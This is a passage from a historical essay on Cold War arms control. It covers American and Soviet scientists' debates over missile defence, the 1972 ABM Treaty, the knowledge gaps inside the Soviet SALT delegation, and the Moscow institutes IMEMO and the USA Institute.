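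McDonnell blames the failure on the Soviet scientists' orders to dispute any evidence for intrusive inspection. The American scientists had instructions too, but at least one of them argued against his own political preference. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, had presented a paper in 1958 to prove that nobody could muffle an underground explosion. In 1959 he defended a new theory that a large cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, though this hurt the case for a ban. No Soviet scientist did the same. Fedorov, Sadovsky and several others attended both meetings. They accepted unwelcome data in 1958 but rejected such data in 1959, when they had a finished agreement to protect. Any claim that American scientists later persuaded their Soviet colleagues about missile defence has to allow for this.

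### The argument

The conference on surprise attack failed, but it continued to matter in American theory. In a recollection quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling later connected it with his idea of stable mutual deterrence. A defence that could block retaliation threatened that stability.

Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, sums up the case against missile defences as an argument that they were both futile and counterproductive. They were futile because an attacker could defeat them cheaply. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light object, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and radar may be unable to tell them apart. The defender then has to fire an expensive interceptor at every balloon or risk letting a warhead through.

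Missile defences were counterproductive because the other side would add missiles to get past them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country wants 100 warheads to reach their targets in retaliation, and that its rival builds 200 interceptors, each of which can be fired at one warhead. If half the interceptors work, the first country needs 200 warheads. But its planners cannot test the rival's interceptors, so they might cautiously assume that 80 per cent will work and buy 260 warheads. If only half the interceptors then work, 160 warheads get through, and the rival suffers more damage than if it had built no defence.

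Something like this did happen when American planners justified putting several warheads on each missile partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. The argument against missile defence is weaker when the attack is small or comes from a country that cannot afford decoys. It also assumes that the rival will always pay to restore its ability to retaliate, which was a safe assumption about the two superpowers in the 1960s.

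### Pugwash, the Doty group and Foster's lunch

The Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where scientists from both blocs first met in July 1957, gave American physicists a regular place to meet Soviet colleagues without negotiating for their governments. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defence. The Soviet participants were not convinced. That autumn General Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet regular at these meetings, published an article defending anti-missile systems as a contribution to peace.

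Pugwash meetings were large and covered many subjects. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, organised a smaller Soviet-American study group on disarmament that first met in 1964. Its members could return to the same argument over several years. The Americans included Ruina; Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser; and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The Soviet members included Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences who also led the Soviet Pugwash group, and Lev Artsimovich, who ran Soviet research on nuclear fusion.

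These men were senior, but they did not make policy. Millionshchikov worked directly under Keldysh, whom Brezhnev trusted. That was probably the shortest route from an American physicist to the Soviet leadership. The route is plausible, but it is an inference from who worked with whom.

Foster took a more direct route. On 16 January 1964, five years after his failure in Geneva, Foster, by then director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had a long talk with Dobrynin over lunch. He suggested that both countries give up building large missile defences, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Nazarkin, in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes Dobrynin's memoirs on the conversation and adds that the Soviet view at the time was negative. The Soviet Union had already started building a system around Moscow.

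The idea reached Moscow through the embassy and through the scientists in the same month, which makes it very hard to tell which channel mattered. An ambassador's report had the advantage of going to people who could act on it. But Dobrynin told the 1994 conference that he often found it difficult even to report what the Americans were talking about, and could not tell whether they were serious or trying to impress him (Savranskaya and Welch). The physicists could at least discuss the decoys and radars with people who understood them.

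### Glassboro and Sakharov's letter

President Johnson and Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, met in June 1967 at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told Kosygin that the United States would expand its offensive forces if the Soviet Union deployed missile defences. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin was furious and replied that defence was moral and offence was immoral. Nazarkin describes the general Soviet view of the time in the same terms. Marshall Shulman, an American specialist on Soviet policy, told the 1994 conference that Glassboro had shown that the two governments understood the purpose of nuclear weapons differently.

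Many Americans took Kosygin's answer as a sign that the Soviet leadership did not understand deterrence. They may have been right, but Kosygin might still have wanted limits on offensive weapons first even if he had followed the whole argument. The United States was well ahead in offensive missiles in 1967, and McNamara was asking the Soviet Union to limit the one kind of weapon in which it had a lead. American policy was also not very consistent. In a speech in San Francisco that September, McNamara repeated the case against a large missile defence but announced that the United States would build a smaller one to defend against China.

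On 21 July 1967, less than a month after Glassboro, Andrei Sakharov wrote to Mikhail Suslov, the Politburo member responsible for ideology. Sakharov was a student of Tamm's and the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. He urged the leadership to accept the American offer of a moratorium on missile defences, arguing that this would serve Soviet interests. He also asked permission to publish an article on the subject in a Soviet newspaper, written as a dialogue with the journalist Ernst Henri, which he hoped would help American scientists restrain the hawks in their own country.

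The leadership refused permission. In 1968 Sakharov expressed similar views in a much broader essay that described an effective defence against a massive missile attack as practically impossible. It circulated in typescript and appeared abroad in July, and the authorities barred him from secret work. Sakharov had been unable to get an article into a newspaper, although few people outside the leadership had more standing and he knew the weapons better than anyone who attended Pugwash.

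Sakharov's letter also suggests that American persuasion was not the only source of Soviet doubts about missile defence. He did secret work at a closed laboratory and was not a member of Doty's group. He knew about the American proposal and followed the American debate, but as a weapons designer he could judge for himself whether an interceptor would find a warhead among decoys. The other part of the argument, about how the other side would react, was less likely to come up in a weapons laboratory.

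### Why Moscow agreed

On 1 July 1968 the American and Soviet governments announced that they would negotiate on strategic weapons. The best direct evidence that American scientists had some influence on this decision is a letter about Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative that a group of Soviet scientists sent to the Federation of American Scientists in 1983. Von Hippel, who chaired the federation, reports that they recalled how American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile and counterproductive. They asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. Jeremy Stone, who drafted the reply, had gone to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty.

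The letter is useful testimony, because Soviet scientists had little reason to credit foreigners with their elders' views unless this was at least partly true. But they wanted the recipients' help, and reminding them of past success was a good way to ask for it. Von Hippel and Stone belonged to the organisation that the letter praised. The letter was also about physicists, and does not show that the physicists convinced the Politburo.

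There are at least three other explanations, the first of which is cost. Foster's estimate of $15 billion to $20 billion was based on American prices, but a nationwide Soviet system would also have been enormously expensive, and the country was already spending heavily to catch up in offensive missiles.

The second is that the Moscow system did not work well, and the people who built it could see this without attending scientists' meetings. It had only 64 interceptors when it was finished, and the United States could have exhausted them with a small part of its force. Multiple warheads made the problem much worse.

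The third explanation is fear of American technology. On 24 June 1968 the US Senate voted to go ahead with the smaller system that McNamara had announced. Three days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said publicly that Moscow was ready to talk. The Soviet system could not have reached a decision in three days, so the vote can explain at most the timing of the announcement. But the American programme had been growing since 1967, and the Soviet leaders had good reason to expect that an American defence would soon be better than theirs.

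The later history of the argument supports this third explanation. Nazarkin notes that the two sides had swapped positions by the 1980s, when the United States wanted to build defences and the Soviet Union insisted on the treaty exactly as signed. Each government found missile defence most dangerous when the other side was building it. If persuasion alone explained the Soviet position, Soviet leaders should also have lost interest in their own defences. But when the Americans offered a choice in April 1970 between defending only the capitals and having no defences at all, the Soviet delegation quickly chose to defend the capitals, which let the Soviet Union keep the Moscow system.

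Still, these explanations do not make the scientists irrelevant. Cost and poor performance were reasons to stop building defences around Moscow, which the Soviet Union could have done without a treaty. To want a treaty, it also had to want to stop the American system, which meant believing that an American defence could threaten Soviet retaliation. This was half of what the Americans had been arguing since 1964. The Soviet leaders may never have accepted the other half, that their own defences were a threat to peace, but they could sign the treaty without accepting it.

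Most likely, the meetings gave senior Soviet scientists a worked-out case for an agreement and confidence that influential Americans were serious about one, while weak technology and American competition made the Soviet leadership willing to listen. Without those two conditions, the scientists would probably have had no more success than Sakharov did.

### What the treaty contained

The negotiators still had to agree on what to limit. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat whose account Nazarkin reprints, recalled that at the start the United States mainly wanted limits on missile defence and the Soviet Union limits on offensive weapons. By the end of 1970 Moscow was proposing a separate agreement on missile defence, and the Americans now insisted on including offensive weapons. In May 1971 the two governments settled on a permanent treaty limiting defences, along with some restrictions on offensive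 weapons. Brezhnev and President Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

The treaty banned both a nationwide defence and preparing a base for one. It allowed each country two sites, one to protect the capital and the other to protect a field of missile silos, each within a radius of 150 kilometres. A few interceptors around silos could help retaliatory missiles survive, but the 100 allowed at each site could not protect a country's cities from a large attack. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow system, which was well under the limit. The United States chose a silo field in North Dakota and closed the site in 1976, within months of completing it.

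Other terms were meant to stop either side from getting around these numerical limits. Neither could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Nor could they give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to intercept strategic missiles. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could not guide interceptors over its interior. Large radars take years to build and are hard to hide, so this rule also gave each side early notice if the other was preparing a nationwide defence.

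Under the treaty, each country would use satellites and other "national technical means" to check the other's compliance, and neither would interfere with the other's means of checking. This avoided the control posts and inspectors that had caused so much trouble in 1958. A Standing Consultative Commission would discuss complaints. The treaty had no expiry date, but Article XV let either country leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002.

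## What the Soviet delegation knew at SALT

The ABM Treaty's rules on radars and interceptors were too technical for diplomats to write alone. The Soviet delegation at SALT included people who had spent their careers on such equipment, but secrecy rules often stopped them from sharing what they knew with the delegation's diplomats, most of whom lacked that experience.

### The two teams

Vladimir Semenov led the Soviet delegation from the first session, in Helsinki in November 1969. He had been a deputy foreign minister for more than a decade and worked mainly on Germany. Most of his senior colleagues came from the armed forces and the ministries that built weapons. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, a first deputy chief of the General Staff, had access to war plans and figures on Soviet forces that the Foreign Ministry never saw. Aleksandr Shchukin, who was 69 when the talks began, was a specialist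 in radio physics and radio engineering and a lieutenant general of the engineering service, according to a biographical note from the National Security Archive. Petr Pleshakov was a deputy minister of the radio industry, which built the radars for missile defence.

Shchukin and Pleshakov were well suited to negotiating about radars and interceptors, and probably less so to negotiating about missile payloads. Oleg Grinevsky, one of the diplomats, was deputy chief of the Foreign Ministry's international organisations division. The U.S. State Department lists him as a delegation member from 1969 and as a participant that April in technical talks on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, so at least one Soviet diplomat arrived with some technical experience.

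President Nixon appointed five delegates. Their executive secretary described them in an oral history, *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (Garthoff 1998). The table lists them beside the best-known members of the Soviet team.

| Role | Soviet delegation | American delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Semenov, deputy foreign minister | Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |
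| Senior officer | Ogarkov, General Staff | General Royal Allison, for the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Scientist | Shchukin, radio physics | Harold Brown, a physicist and then a university president |
| Defence | Pleshakov, Ministry of the Radio Industry | Paul Nitze, for the Defense Department |
| Diplomat | Grinevsky, Foreign Ministry | Llewellyn Thompson, then Graham Parsons, for the State Department |

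The two columns look much alike, but the teams differed in how widely they shared knowledge among their own members. The five Americans and Garthoff usually met several times a day. When they wanted a point studied, Garthoff told his deputy, Sidney Graybeal, who called in staff from each agency to write the study. Smith even showed the other delegates most of the private messages he received from Henry Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger thought that only Smith was reading them.

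The Americans also had Garthoff, who spoke Russian, had written his doctoral dissertation on Soviet military doctrine at RAND in the early 1950s, and had then drafted intelligence estimates of Soviet policy for the CIA. He had no counterpart among the Soviet diplomats, who were not free to study their own country's doctrine or publish books about it.

The Soviet delegation still included military officers in the second round. The CIA's *SALT Two-1 US/USSR Plenary Meeting No. 3* (1972), a record of a session in Geneva on 28 November, lists thirteen people on each side, not counting interpreters. Five of the Soviets are listed with a military rank, compared with two of the Americans. Shchukin is listed as "Mr", although he was also a general.

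### Minuteman and the SS-9

The most famous story about Soviet ignorance at SALT comes from John Newhouse's *Cold Dawn* (1973), a history of the talks that relied heavily on American officials. Graham Allison's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (1974) retold it. At a formal session near the start of the talks, Semenov became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was larger. The SS-9 weighed roughly five times as much and was the Soviet missile that most worried the Americans. Ogarkov broke with Soviet protocol by interrupting to correct his chairman. He then urged a senior American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, since "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues."

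Allison found it puzzling that a man in Semenov's position could make such a mistake. The missiles' names may partly explain it. "SS-9" was the Western designation for what the Soviet military called the R-36, so Semenov had to match two foreign labels to two missiles, one of which his own government would not describe to him. Mixing up labels is a smaller failing than not knowing what one's country has built, but a chief negotiator who could not identify the SS-9 was still poorly prepared, because the missile was largely why the Americans had come to Helsinki.

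Ogarkov's request is stranger than Semenov's mistake. By "civilian colleagues" he must have meant the diplomats, since he can hardly have meant Pleshakov, whose ministry built military radars, or Shchukin. The Americans could not do what he asked, because nobody can negotiate a limit on a missile without describing it. The request implies that Soviet diplomats were already learning about Soviet weapons from the Americans.

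This anecdote is limited evidence, because it reached print through Americans and concerns only the opening phase of talks that lasted for years. Garthoff, who dealt with the Soviet team throughout the first round, is milder in his oral history, saying only that some of the subjects were ones in which Semenov "didn't have that much expertise". His account supports the view that Semenov was weak on the weapons, but Ogarkov's interruption shows that this was not true of the whole delegation.

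### Dobrynin's testimony

The broader claim that Soviet diplomats as a class knew almost nothing about nuclear strategy rests mainly on what Dobrynin said at the 1994 conference at the Musgrove plantation in Georgia. Besides his remark about learning everything from American sources, he said, according to the transcript edited by Savranskaya and Welch, that the General Staff discussed first strikes and options for using nuclear weapons but the Foreign Ministry did not. He said he had never heard what Soviet military doctrine was, except that the country was always on the defensive, and that he did not know how powerful the missiles were or whether a Soviet first strike could destroy the American forces.

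This shaped how the diplomats bargained. Dobrynin said they had no elaborate theory behind their positions, so they compared numbers of weapons and insisted on having as many as the Americans. He claimed that the Soviet side never offered a figure for its own nuclear arms, but waited for the Americans to state one and then agreed, or sometimes added or subtracted a little.

Soviet diplomats also used American names for Soviet weapons. During SALT II, the two governments argued for years over a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. Dobrynin told the conference, in the part of the transcript held by the National Security Archive, that he used only this name in his telegrams to Moscow because he did not know the Russian one, Tu-22M. He never saw the aircraft, though he eventually came across a photograph of it in an American magazine. When he asked Gromyko, the foreign minister, whether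 the diplomats could visit a factory or an airfield to see what they were negotiating about, he was told it was impossible.

Dobrynin, at least, did not lack technical aptitude. He had graduated from the Moscow Aviation Institute and had friends in an aircraft design bureau. He picked up some information from officers and KGB men he knew personally, who told him what he needed and then asked him not to reveal that they had. But if General Detinov said that a certain missile should count as equal to another in a ratio of one to five, Dobrynin had no basis for disputing it. Kornienko, the Foreign Ministry's specialist on America, took part in the interagency Five and knew somewhat more, but Dobrynin thought that Kornienko's knowledge was shaky too.

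Dobrynin was recalling events fifteen to twenty-five years old before an audience that laughed at his jokes, and he admitted he was exaggerating. He had also spent the SALT years at the Washington embassy, not on the delegation. His account was somewhat self-serving too, since it blamed the military for rigid Soviet diplomacy. He called the team in Geneva very good and said that its diplomats, officers and KGB men worked closely together, although their institutions at home did not.

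Generals Detinov and Starodubov, who were both in the room, had evidently described a good deal of orderly military planning, while Sergei Tarasenko, from the Foreign Ministry, had said there was none. Dobrynin told the Americans that the truth was in between. He thought the generals were right about their own work and that Tarasenko was accurately describing how the planning looked from a ministry that was not allowed to see it. His explanation is also the most sensible reading of the evidence from the General Staff, which had been calculating missile silo survival since the mid-1960s.

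Soviet negotiators at SALT did more than count missiles. According to the CIA record, Semenov read out a statement on 28 November 1972 arguing that where a weapon is based matters as much as how many there are. He asked the Americans to imagine a "side A" with submarine bases in other countries, close to "side B". Side A's submarines would spend less time travelling, so more of them would be within range at any moment. He said this was equivalent to having a larger fleet.

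An example with invented numbers shows why the reasoning is sound. Suppose a submarine can stay at sea for 60 days. If it sails from a distant home port, it needs 10 days to reach its patrol area and 10 to return, which leaves 40 days within range. If it sails from a forward base, it needs only two days each way, which leaves 56. Thirty submarines with forward bases therefore provide as many days within range as 42 without them. A treaty that allowed each side 30 submarines would favor the side with forward bases, even though the limits were equal.

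Semenov therefore proposed closing submarine bases in third countries and keeping both missile submarines and aircraft carriers out of range of the other side's territory. The proposal would have required the United States to give up far more than the Soviet Union, but it rested on an argument about geography and time that any American strategist would have recognised. Semenov was reading a prepared text, which shows what Moscow's interagency process could draft but is little evidence of whether he could have defended the argument if an American had asked about patrol times.

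### Talking around the gap

Semenov tried to avoid interruptions of that kind. Smith wanted to explore possible compromises with him in private, a normal practice between heads of delegation, but Semenov would not. Instead, he privately chose two members of his staff to hold such conversations with Garthoff.

Garthoff thought this arrangement kept Semenov one step away from subjects he did not know well and protected him politically, because he could disown anything his aides had said. Garthoff met the two men over lunch or in other informal settings, usually with Parsons or another official from the State Department or the arms control agency. He could speak for Smith, and he wrote up the conversations for him, normally shared the reports with the other senior delegates, and sent them to Washington.

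Formal statements at SALT committed governments, so neither side could easily use them to ask what the other meant. At lunch an American could suggest an idea, explain why it might help both sides, and hear a first reaction. The Soviet aides could then discuss it with Semenov and the officers on their team before anyone had to take a position. These conversations helped Soviet diplomats, who found it hard to get information from their own military, learn which questions to ask.

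Staff from the Defense Department, and perhaps from the Joint Chiefs, resented the channel because the real bargaining seemed to be moving into conversations they did not attend. At one point Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, complained to the White House about how the delegation was working. Much of the exploratory talking took place without the American military, although Ogarkov had wanted the two militaries to discuss hardware without the Soviet diplomats.

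The delegations also set up small working groups for technical subjects. CIA's *First Meeting of 'Joint SCC Working Group'* (1972) records a meeting of one such group on 30 November 1972, about the ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission. Graybeal led the American side, and the Soviet members included Starodubov, then a colonel. Graybeal suggested following the procedures of earlier SALT working groups, so these groups were already an established practice. In them, a Soviet colonel could work through a text with American specialists, even though he could not easily brief his own foreign minister.

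At a higher level, Dobrynin's private meetings with Kissinger served some of the same purpose. Dobrynin told the 1994 conference that such back channels were useful mostly for explaining a proposal in advance. The Carter administration at first gave them up. In March 1977 Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, took a proposal for deep cuts in both arsenals to Moscow, and the Soviet leaders rejected it outright.

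As Savranskaya and Welch record it, Dobrynin's explanation for Moscow's answer was political. Brezhnev's government thought that Carter was abandoning the Vladivostok terms, and it was furious about his support for Soviet dissidents. Dobrynin's evidence also suggests that a lack of explanation was not the cause. He said that Moscow had known for about four months that deep cuts were coming. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow who carried messages before Carter took office, had mentioned a reduction of two or three hundred missiles. Vance recalled going through the proposal in detail with Dobrynin on 21 March, just before the trip. More knowledge of nuclear strategy would probably not have changed Moscow's answer.

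### Learning on the job

A Soviet participant in the first round told the American broadcaster WGBH that the subject had at first been "barely familiar to us, barely researched". The General Staff's planners had researched nuclear war extensively, but neither they nor anyone else in Moscow had done comparable work on limiting the weapons by treaty. The participant said that when the Americans raised a question, the delegation discussed it internally and consulted Moscow before replying. This made the early talks slow, but hearing the American positions helped the Soviet side form its own.

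The same interview shows some of what the delegation learned. The participant explained that the American missile defence plan needed at least three interceptors to stop one incoming missile, and that each interceptor cost as much as the missile, so the defender had to spend at least three times as much as the attacker. American physicists had been making this kind of argument since the early 1960s. By the time of the interview it was also the standard Soviet case against SDI, so the participant may have learned it well after 1972.

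The Soviet negotiators had time to learn because they worked on arms control for years. Semenov led the delegation until 1978, while his American counterpart changed from Smith to U. Alexis Johnson to Paul Warnke. Yuriy Lebedev was a military expert in the first round, which he recalled in *Interview with Yuriy Lebedev, 1986*, and a delegate from 1974 to 1979. Detinov took part in Soviet decisions on arms control from 1969 until the end of the Soviet Union.

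The Americans, by contrast, deliberately broke up their first team. In June 1972 Senator Henry Jackson, a critic of the first agreements, urged Nixon to replace the delegation, and after the November election Nixon did. Smith resigned in January 1973. General Allison and most of the State Department and arms control officials who had worked on SALT lost their places, while Nitze kept his only by objecting strenuously. Garthoff, who had talked with the Soviet delegation more than any other American, spent a year at a government seminar and three years inspecting embassies from Paris to Chad.

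Edward Rowny represented the Joint Chiefs throughout SALT II. In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, he said most of the Soviet negotiators had also worked on SALT I, while the representatives of the State Department, the Defense Department and the arms control agency changed every year or two. Rowny himself tried to leave in 1976, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs persuaded him to stay because the team needed continuity. He said he was the only member there at both the beginning and the end.

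The American side kept more knowledge of the earlier talks than the turnover at the top suggests, partly in files and permanent staff. The American list from November 1972 includes Ralph Earle, who headed the delegation when Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in 1979, and James Timbie, a physicist who advised the government on arms control for decades afterward. But a Soviet delegate who had attended ten years of talks could remember what an American had said about a clause in 1971, while the American across the table had often not been there.

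Long service helped the Soviet diplomats only to the extent that the military would share its data with them. The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze ICBM launchers without stating how many there were, and the figure of 1,618 Soviet launchers was an American count. In SALT II the Americans insisted that the two governments agree on the numbers. The Soviet side then had to deal with the question of sharing data, because both sides needed to know what a number included before they could agree on it.

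Satellite photographs of a silo do not show which missile is inside, so the treaty counted launchers by type. According to the text reprinted by the National Academies, if one launcher had been developed and tested for launching an ICBM, all launchers of that type counted, except those used for tests and training. The two sides also listed exceptions, such as 177 old American Atlas and Titan I launchers that were out of service and partly dismantled. To fill in the Soviet figures, somebody had to go through the Soviet forces category by category and give the results to the diplomats, who gave them to the Americans.

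In a memorandum dated 18 June 1979, the Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504. The United States declared 1,054, 656 and 573, a total of 2,283. The Soviet Union would have had to give up 104 to meet the treaty's first ceiling of 2,400, and another 150 to meet the later ceiling of 2,250. So Dobrynin's claim that Soviet negotiators never gave a figure cannot be right for the end of SALT II, although it may well be right for most of the years before.

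According to American accounts, when the Soviet side agreed to hand over its data, Semenov told Warnke that they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The remark may have been embellished, since it is so neat and comes from the side that had won the point. The data gave American intelligence little new information. The disclosure mattered more to the Soviet diplomats, who for once were discussing their country's forces with official Soviet figures.

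*The Soviet style of negotiation*, in the Christian Science Monitor, reported what veteran American negotiators thought of their Soviet counterparts by March 1985, when new talks opened in Geneva. They thought Soviet civilian negotiators knew much more about American weapons than they once had, and now had more control over the negotiations than the military did. But they thought the American delegation still tended to know more about both sides' arsenals. These Americans were judging their opponents and may have mistaken tight instructions for ignorance, since they also said Soviet negotiators had less freedom to explore than Americans did. The improvement they described was in knowledge of American weapons, which a Soviet diplomat could get from American magazines and years of negotiating with Americans.

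The American advantage was also narrower than it sounds, because it was mostly knowledge of hardware. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises the conclusion Hines and his colleagues drew from their interviews, that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. The Americans could tell Semenov how big the SS-9 was, but they knew less about why his government wanted it. Soviet officers could have told them something about that, but they were the people least free to speak. At Musgrove, Dobrynin found it ironic that neither country had intended to strike first. He said many issues could have been solved on the spot if this had been clear from the start. That was optimistic, since each side would have needed a reason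 to believe the other.

The START talks show how much a Soviet diplomat could influence policy by the end of the 1980s. For several years Moscow refused to cut its long-range missiles unless both countries also promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for a fixed period. Nazarkin suspected that the military and the arms industry were behind this demand, because they expected to find ways through an American defence within ten years. He thought it was legally awkward to sign one treaty promising not to withdraw from another. In February 1986 he suggested to Shevardnadze that the Soviet Union should instead declare that it would leave START if the Americans violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze took notes but did not react. Nazarkin became head of the delegation in April 1989, and that September, at a meeting in Wyoming, the Soviet side adopted his approach. This is Nazarkin's own account of his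 success, but a Soviet diplomat in 1969 would have found it very hard even to take part in such an argument.

In the group on defence and space, about twenty Americans faced three Soviet negotiators: an ambassador, a lawyer and Detinov, who by then had worked on arms control for twenty years. Nazarkin says that three were enough because both sides only repeated their positions. Negotiating experience can also be lost. CNA warned in 2024 that without active agreements Russia could end up with a generation of officers who had never taken part in a negotiation.

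Even in 1989, Nazarkin, the head of the Soviet delegation, did not know about some of his own country's relevant research. That December he accompanied eight leading Soviet scientists to two American laboratories that were working on SDI. At Los Alamos, the head of a project to put a particle beam on a rocket addressed his welcome mainly to Professor V. Teplyakov, whose name came last on the Soviet list, which was ordered by rank. Nazarkin learned from the American's speech that the project was based on a discovery Teplyakov had made and published years before.

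## The two academic institutes: IMEMO and the USA Institute

Some Soviet civilians studied nuclear strategy, although few negotiated. The best known worked at two institutes of the Academy of Sciences: the Institute of World Economy and International Relations, known by its Russian initials as IMEMO, and the Institute for the Study of the USA, which added Canada to its name in October 1974. Their researchers read American strategists, met some of them, and wrote papers for the party leadership. They were the nearest Soviet equivalent to the civilians at RAND and Harvard, but they could say much more about American nuclear forces than about Soviet ones.

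### Why the party founded them

According to the CIA's 1969 study *Institute for the USA*, Stalin had badly damaged Soviet research on the West. The economist Eugene Varga, who ran an earlier Academy institute that studied capitalist economies, wrote that the West could avoid an economic crisis for about ten years. Stalin had once thought much the same, but in 1947 he decided that a crisis was imminent and closed the institute. Its researchers moved to a section of another institute, where they could not get foreign publications. In 1950 *Pravda* told economists that every Marxist work on capitalist countries must be "a bill of indictment".

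IMEMO took up Varga's subject again in 1956. By 1964 about thirty of its scholars worked on the United States, a few of them on disarmament. Their papers for the Central Committee included one on how American policy would change if Barry Goldwater became president. Nikolai Inozemtsev, a historian who had been an editor at *Pravda*, became director in 1966.

In August 1967 the Central Committee complained in a decree about how research on capitalist countries was organised, and in December it set up a separate institute for the United States. The director, Georgy Arbatov, was a former journalist who came straight from the Central Committee's staff. Under Stalin, researchers had to accept the doctrine that a handful of Wall Street capitalists decided American policy. Arbatov rejected this and assigned one section of his institute to study how Washington made foreign policy. An official who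 believed the old doctrine would have struggled to understand why American scientists were campaigning against their own government's missile defences.

IMEMO's specialists on America saw Arbatov as a rival. One of them feared that he would "steal our best American experts", because he could pay top salaries. Arbatov said that other institutes would analyse American military matters, though he was also recruiting a group to study arms control.

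Sources disagree slightly about when the USA Institute began and how large the two institutes became. Most of the figures come from Richard Foster (1975), in *U.S./USSR Strategic and Economic Issues*, a record of an American visit to both institutes in 1974. Foster directed the Strategic Studies Center of the Stanford Research Institute and is not the arms control negotiator William Foster. Another date comes from *Unmasking Moscow's "Institute of the U.S.A."* (1982), a hostile report by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who had defected. He wrote it for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

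| Who gave the figures | USA Institute founded | USA Institute staff | IMEMO staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1969 | December 1967 | 140, of whom 60 were full-time researchers; 500 planned | Not given |
| Foster, description of the institutes | 1968 | About 270 | About 500 |
| Harriet Fast Scott, in Foster | Late 1967 | 270, to level off at 350 | Some 500 |
| Marshall Shulman, in Foster | Not given | Approaching 300 | Well over 600 |
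| Levchenko, 1982 | November 1967 | Not given | Not given |

The dates probably mark different steps in setting up the institute, since the party had to approve it, appoint a director and find staff. Shulman may have counted employees whom the institutes left out of the figures they gave to visitors. The totals overstate the number of researchers. Fewer than half of the 350 people planned for the USA Institute were to be professionals, and only a few of the professionals worked on military questions.

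### How a paper reached the Central Committee

Most papers began with an annual plan. The USA Institute's scientific council drew one up and sent it to the Academy, which, according to Foster, had never rejected one. Levchenko thought the real approval came from the International Department, the part of the Central Committee's staff that dealt with foreign communist parties and helped plan foreign policy. Only about 5 per cent of IMEMO's work was done in response to a specific request. Its clients included the Central Committee, the ministries of foreign affairs and foreign trade, and the state planning agency.

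Galina Orionova, a research fellow who defected from the USA Institute, said in a 1980 interview quoted by Levchenko that the Central Committee, the Foreign Ministry and the KGB all ordered papers, and that the writers never learned which of them had ordered a given paper. B. Zanegin, who worked at a similar institute for the Far East, said in 1969 that his institute sent copies of its papers to what he called government bodies, which the CIA took to be Central Committee departments. He said its researchers later recognised parts of their papers in official articles, but that the institute had no direct influence on policy.

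This route bypassed the Little Five, so a paper might persuade an official in the International Department without reaching the people who drafted the delegation's instructions. The directors' personal connections therefore mattered a great deal. Inozemtsev and Arbatov had both graduated in 1949 from the Foreign Ministry's institute of international relations, as had Vadim Zagladin, deputy head of the International Department. Harriet Fast Scott, a specialist on the Soviet military who took part in the 1974 visit, noted that Dobrynin had taught there at the time.

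Inozemtsev told his American guests that IMEMO did not write policy papers. He may have meant that it supplied research and left recommendations to others. When one of the Americans asked Valery Karavayev, the IMEMO graduate student escorting them, whether he would join the Foreign Ministry, he replied that he was going back to the International Department because "that's where the real action is".

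### Where their military knowledge came from

The institutes hired retired officers. By 1974 IMEMO had Rear Admiral A. P. Astafyev, who had represented the Soviet navy at the United Nations, and Colonel D. M. Proektor, a historian. The USA Institute had Lev Semeyko, a former colonel with a degree in military science, and Georgy Svyatov, a former naval captain who had trained as a shipbuilder and written a booklet on nuclear submarines. It also had Mikhail Milstein, a retired general from Soviet military intelligence (the GRU). Shulman, the American specialist on Soviet policy who later attended the 1994 conference, called Milstein "really a very able man".

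These men knew how Soviet officers thought, but their information became more dated every year, and they presumably still had to keep military secrets. The researchers relied heavily on the American press for current information. In 1969 the USA Institute used about 230 American publications, including the *Congressional Record*, and its staff considered *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* their most important newspapers. Orionova said that they also used conversations with visiting American scholars, dispatches from the Soviet news agency, and diplomatic papers that the Foreign Ministry chose to release.

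Half of the USA Institute's professional staff had spent more than six months in the United States. In 1974 the institute received 20 American scholars for two or three weeks each and 400 visitors for a day. One Soviet researcher told Scott that he used her American edition of *Military Strategy*, a Soviet book on doctrine edited by Marshal Sokolovsky, to see what had changed between the Soviet editions.

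### The Moscow symposium of September 1974

Fourteen Americans, more than half of them economists, met about 30 researchers from the two institutes in Moscow from 24 to 27 September 1974. It was their second symposium, after a smaller one in Washington in 1973. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the American side. The rules forbade propaganda and direct quotation. The Soviet hosts recorded the sessions and promised to send the tapes but never did, so Foster's record relies on notes and on the reports the Americans wrote afterwards.

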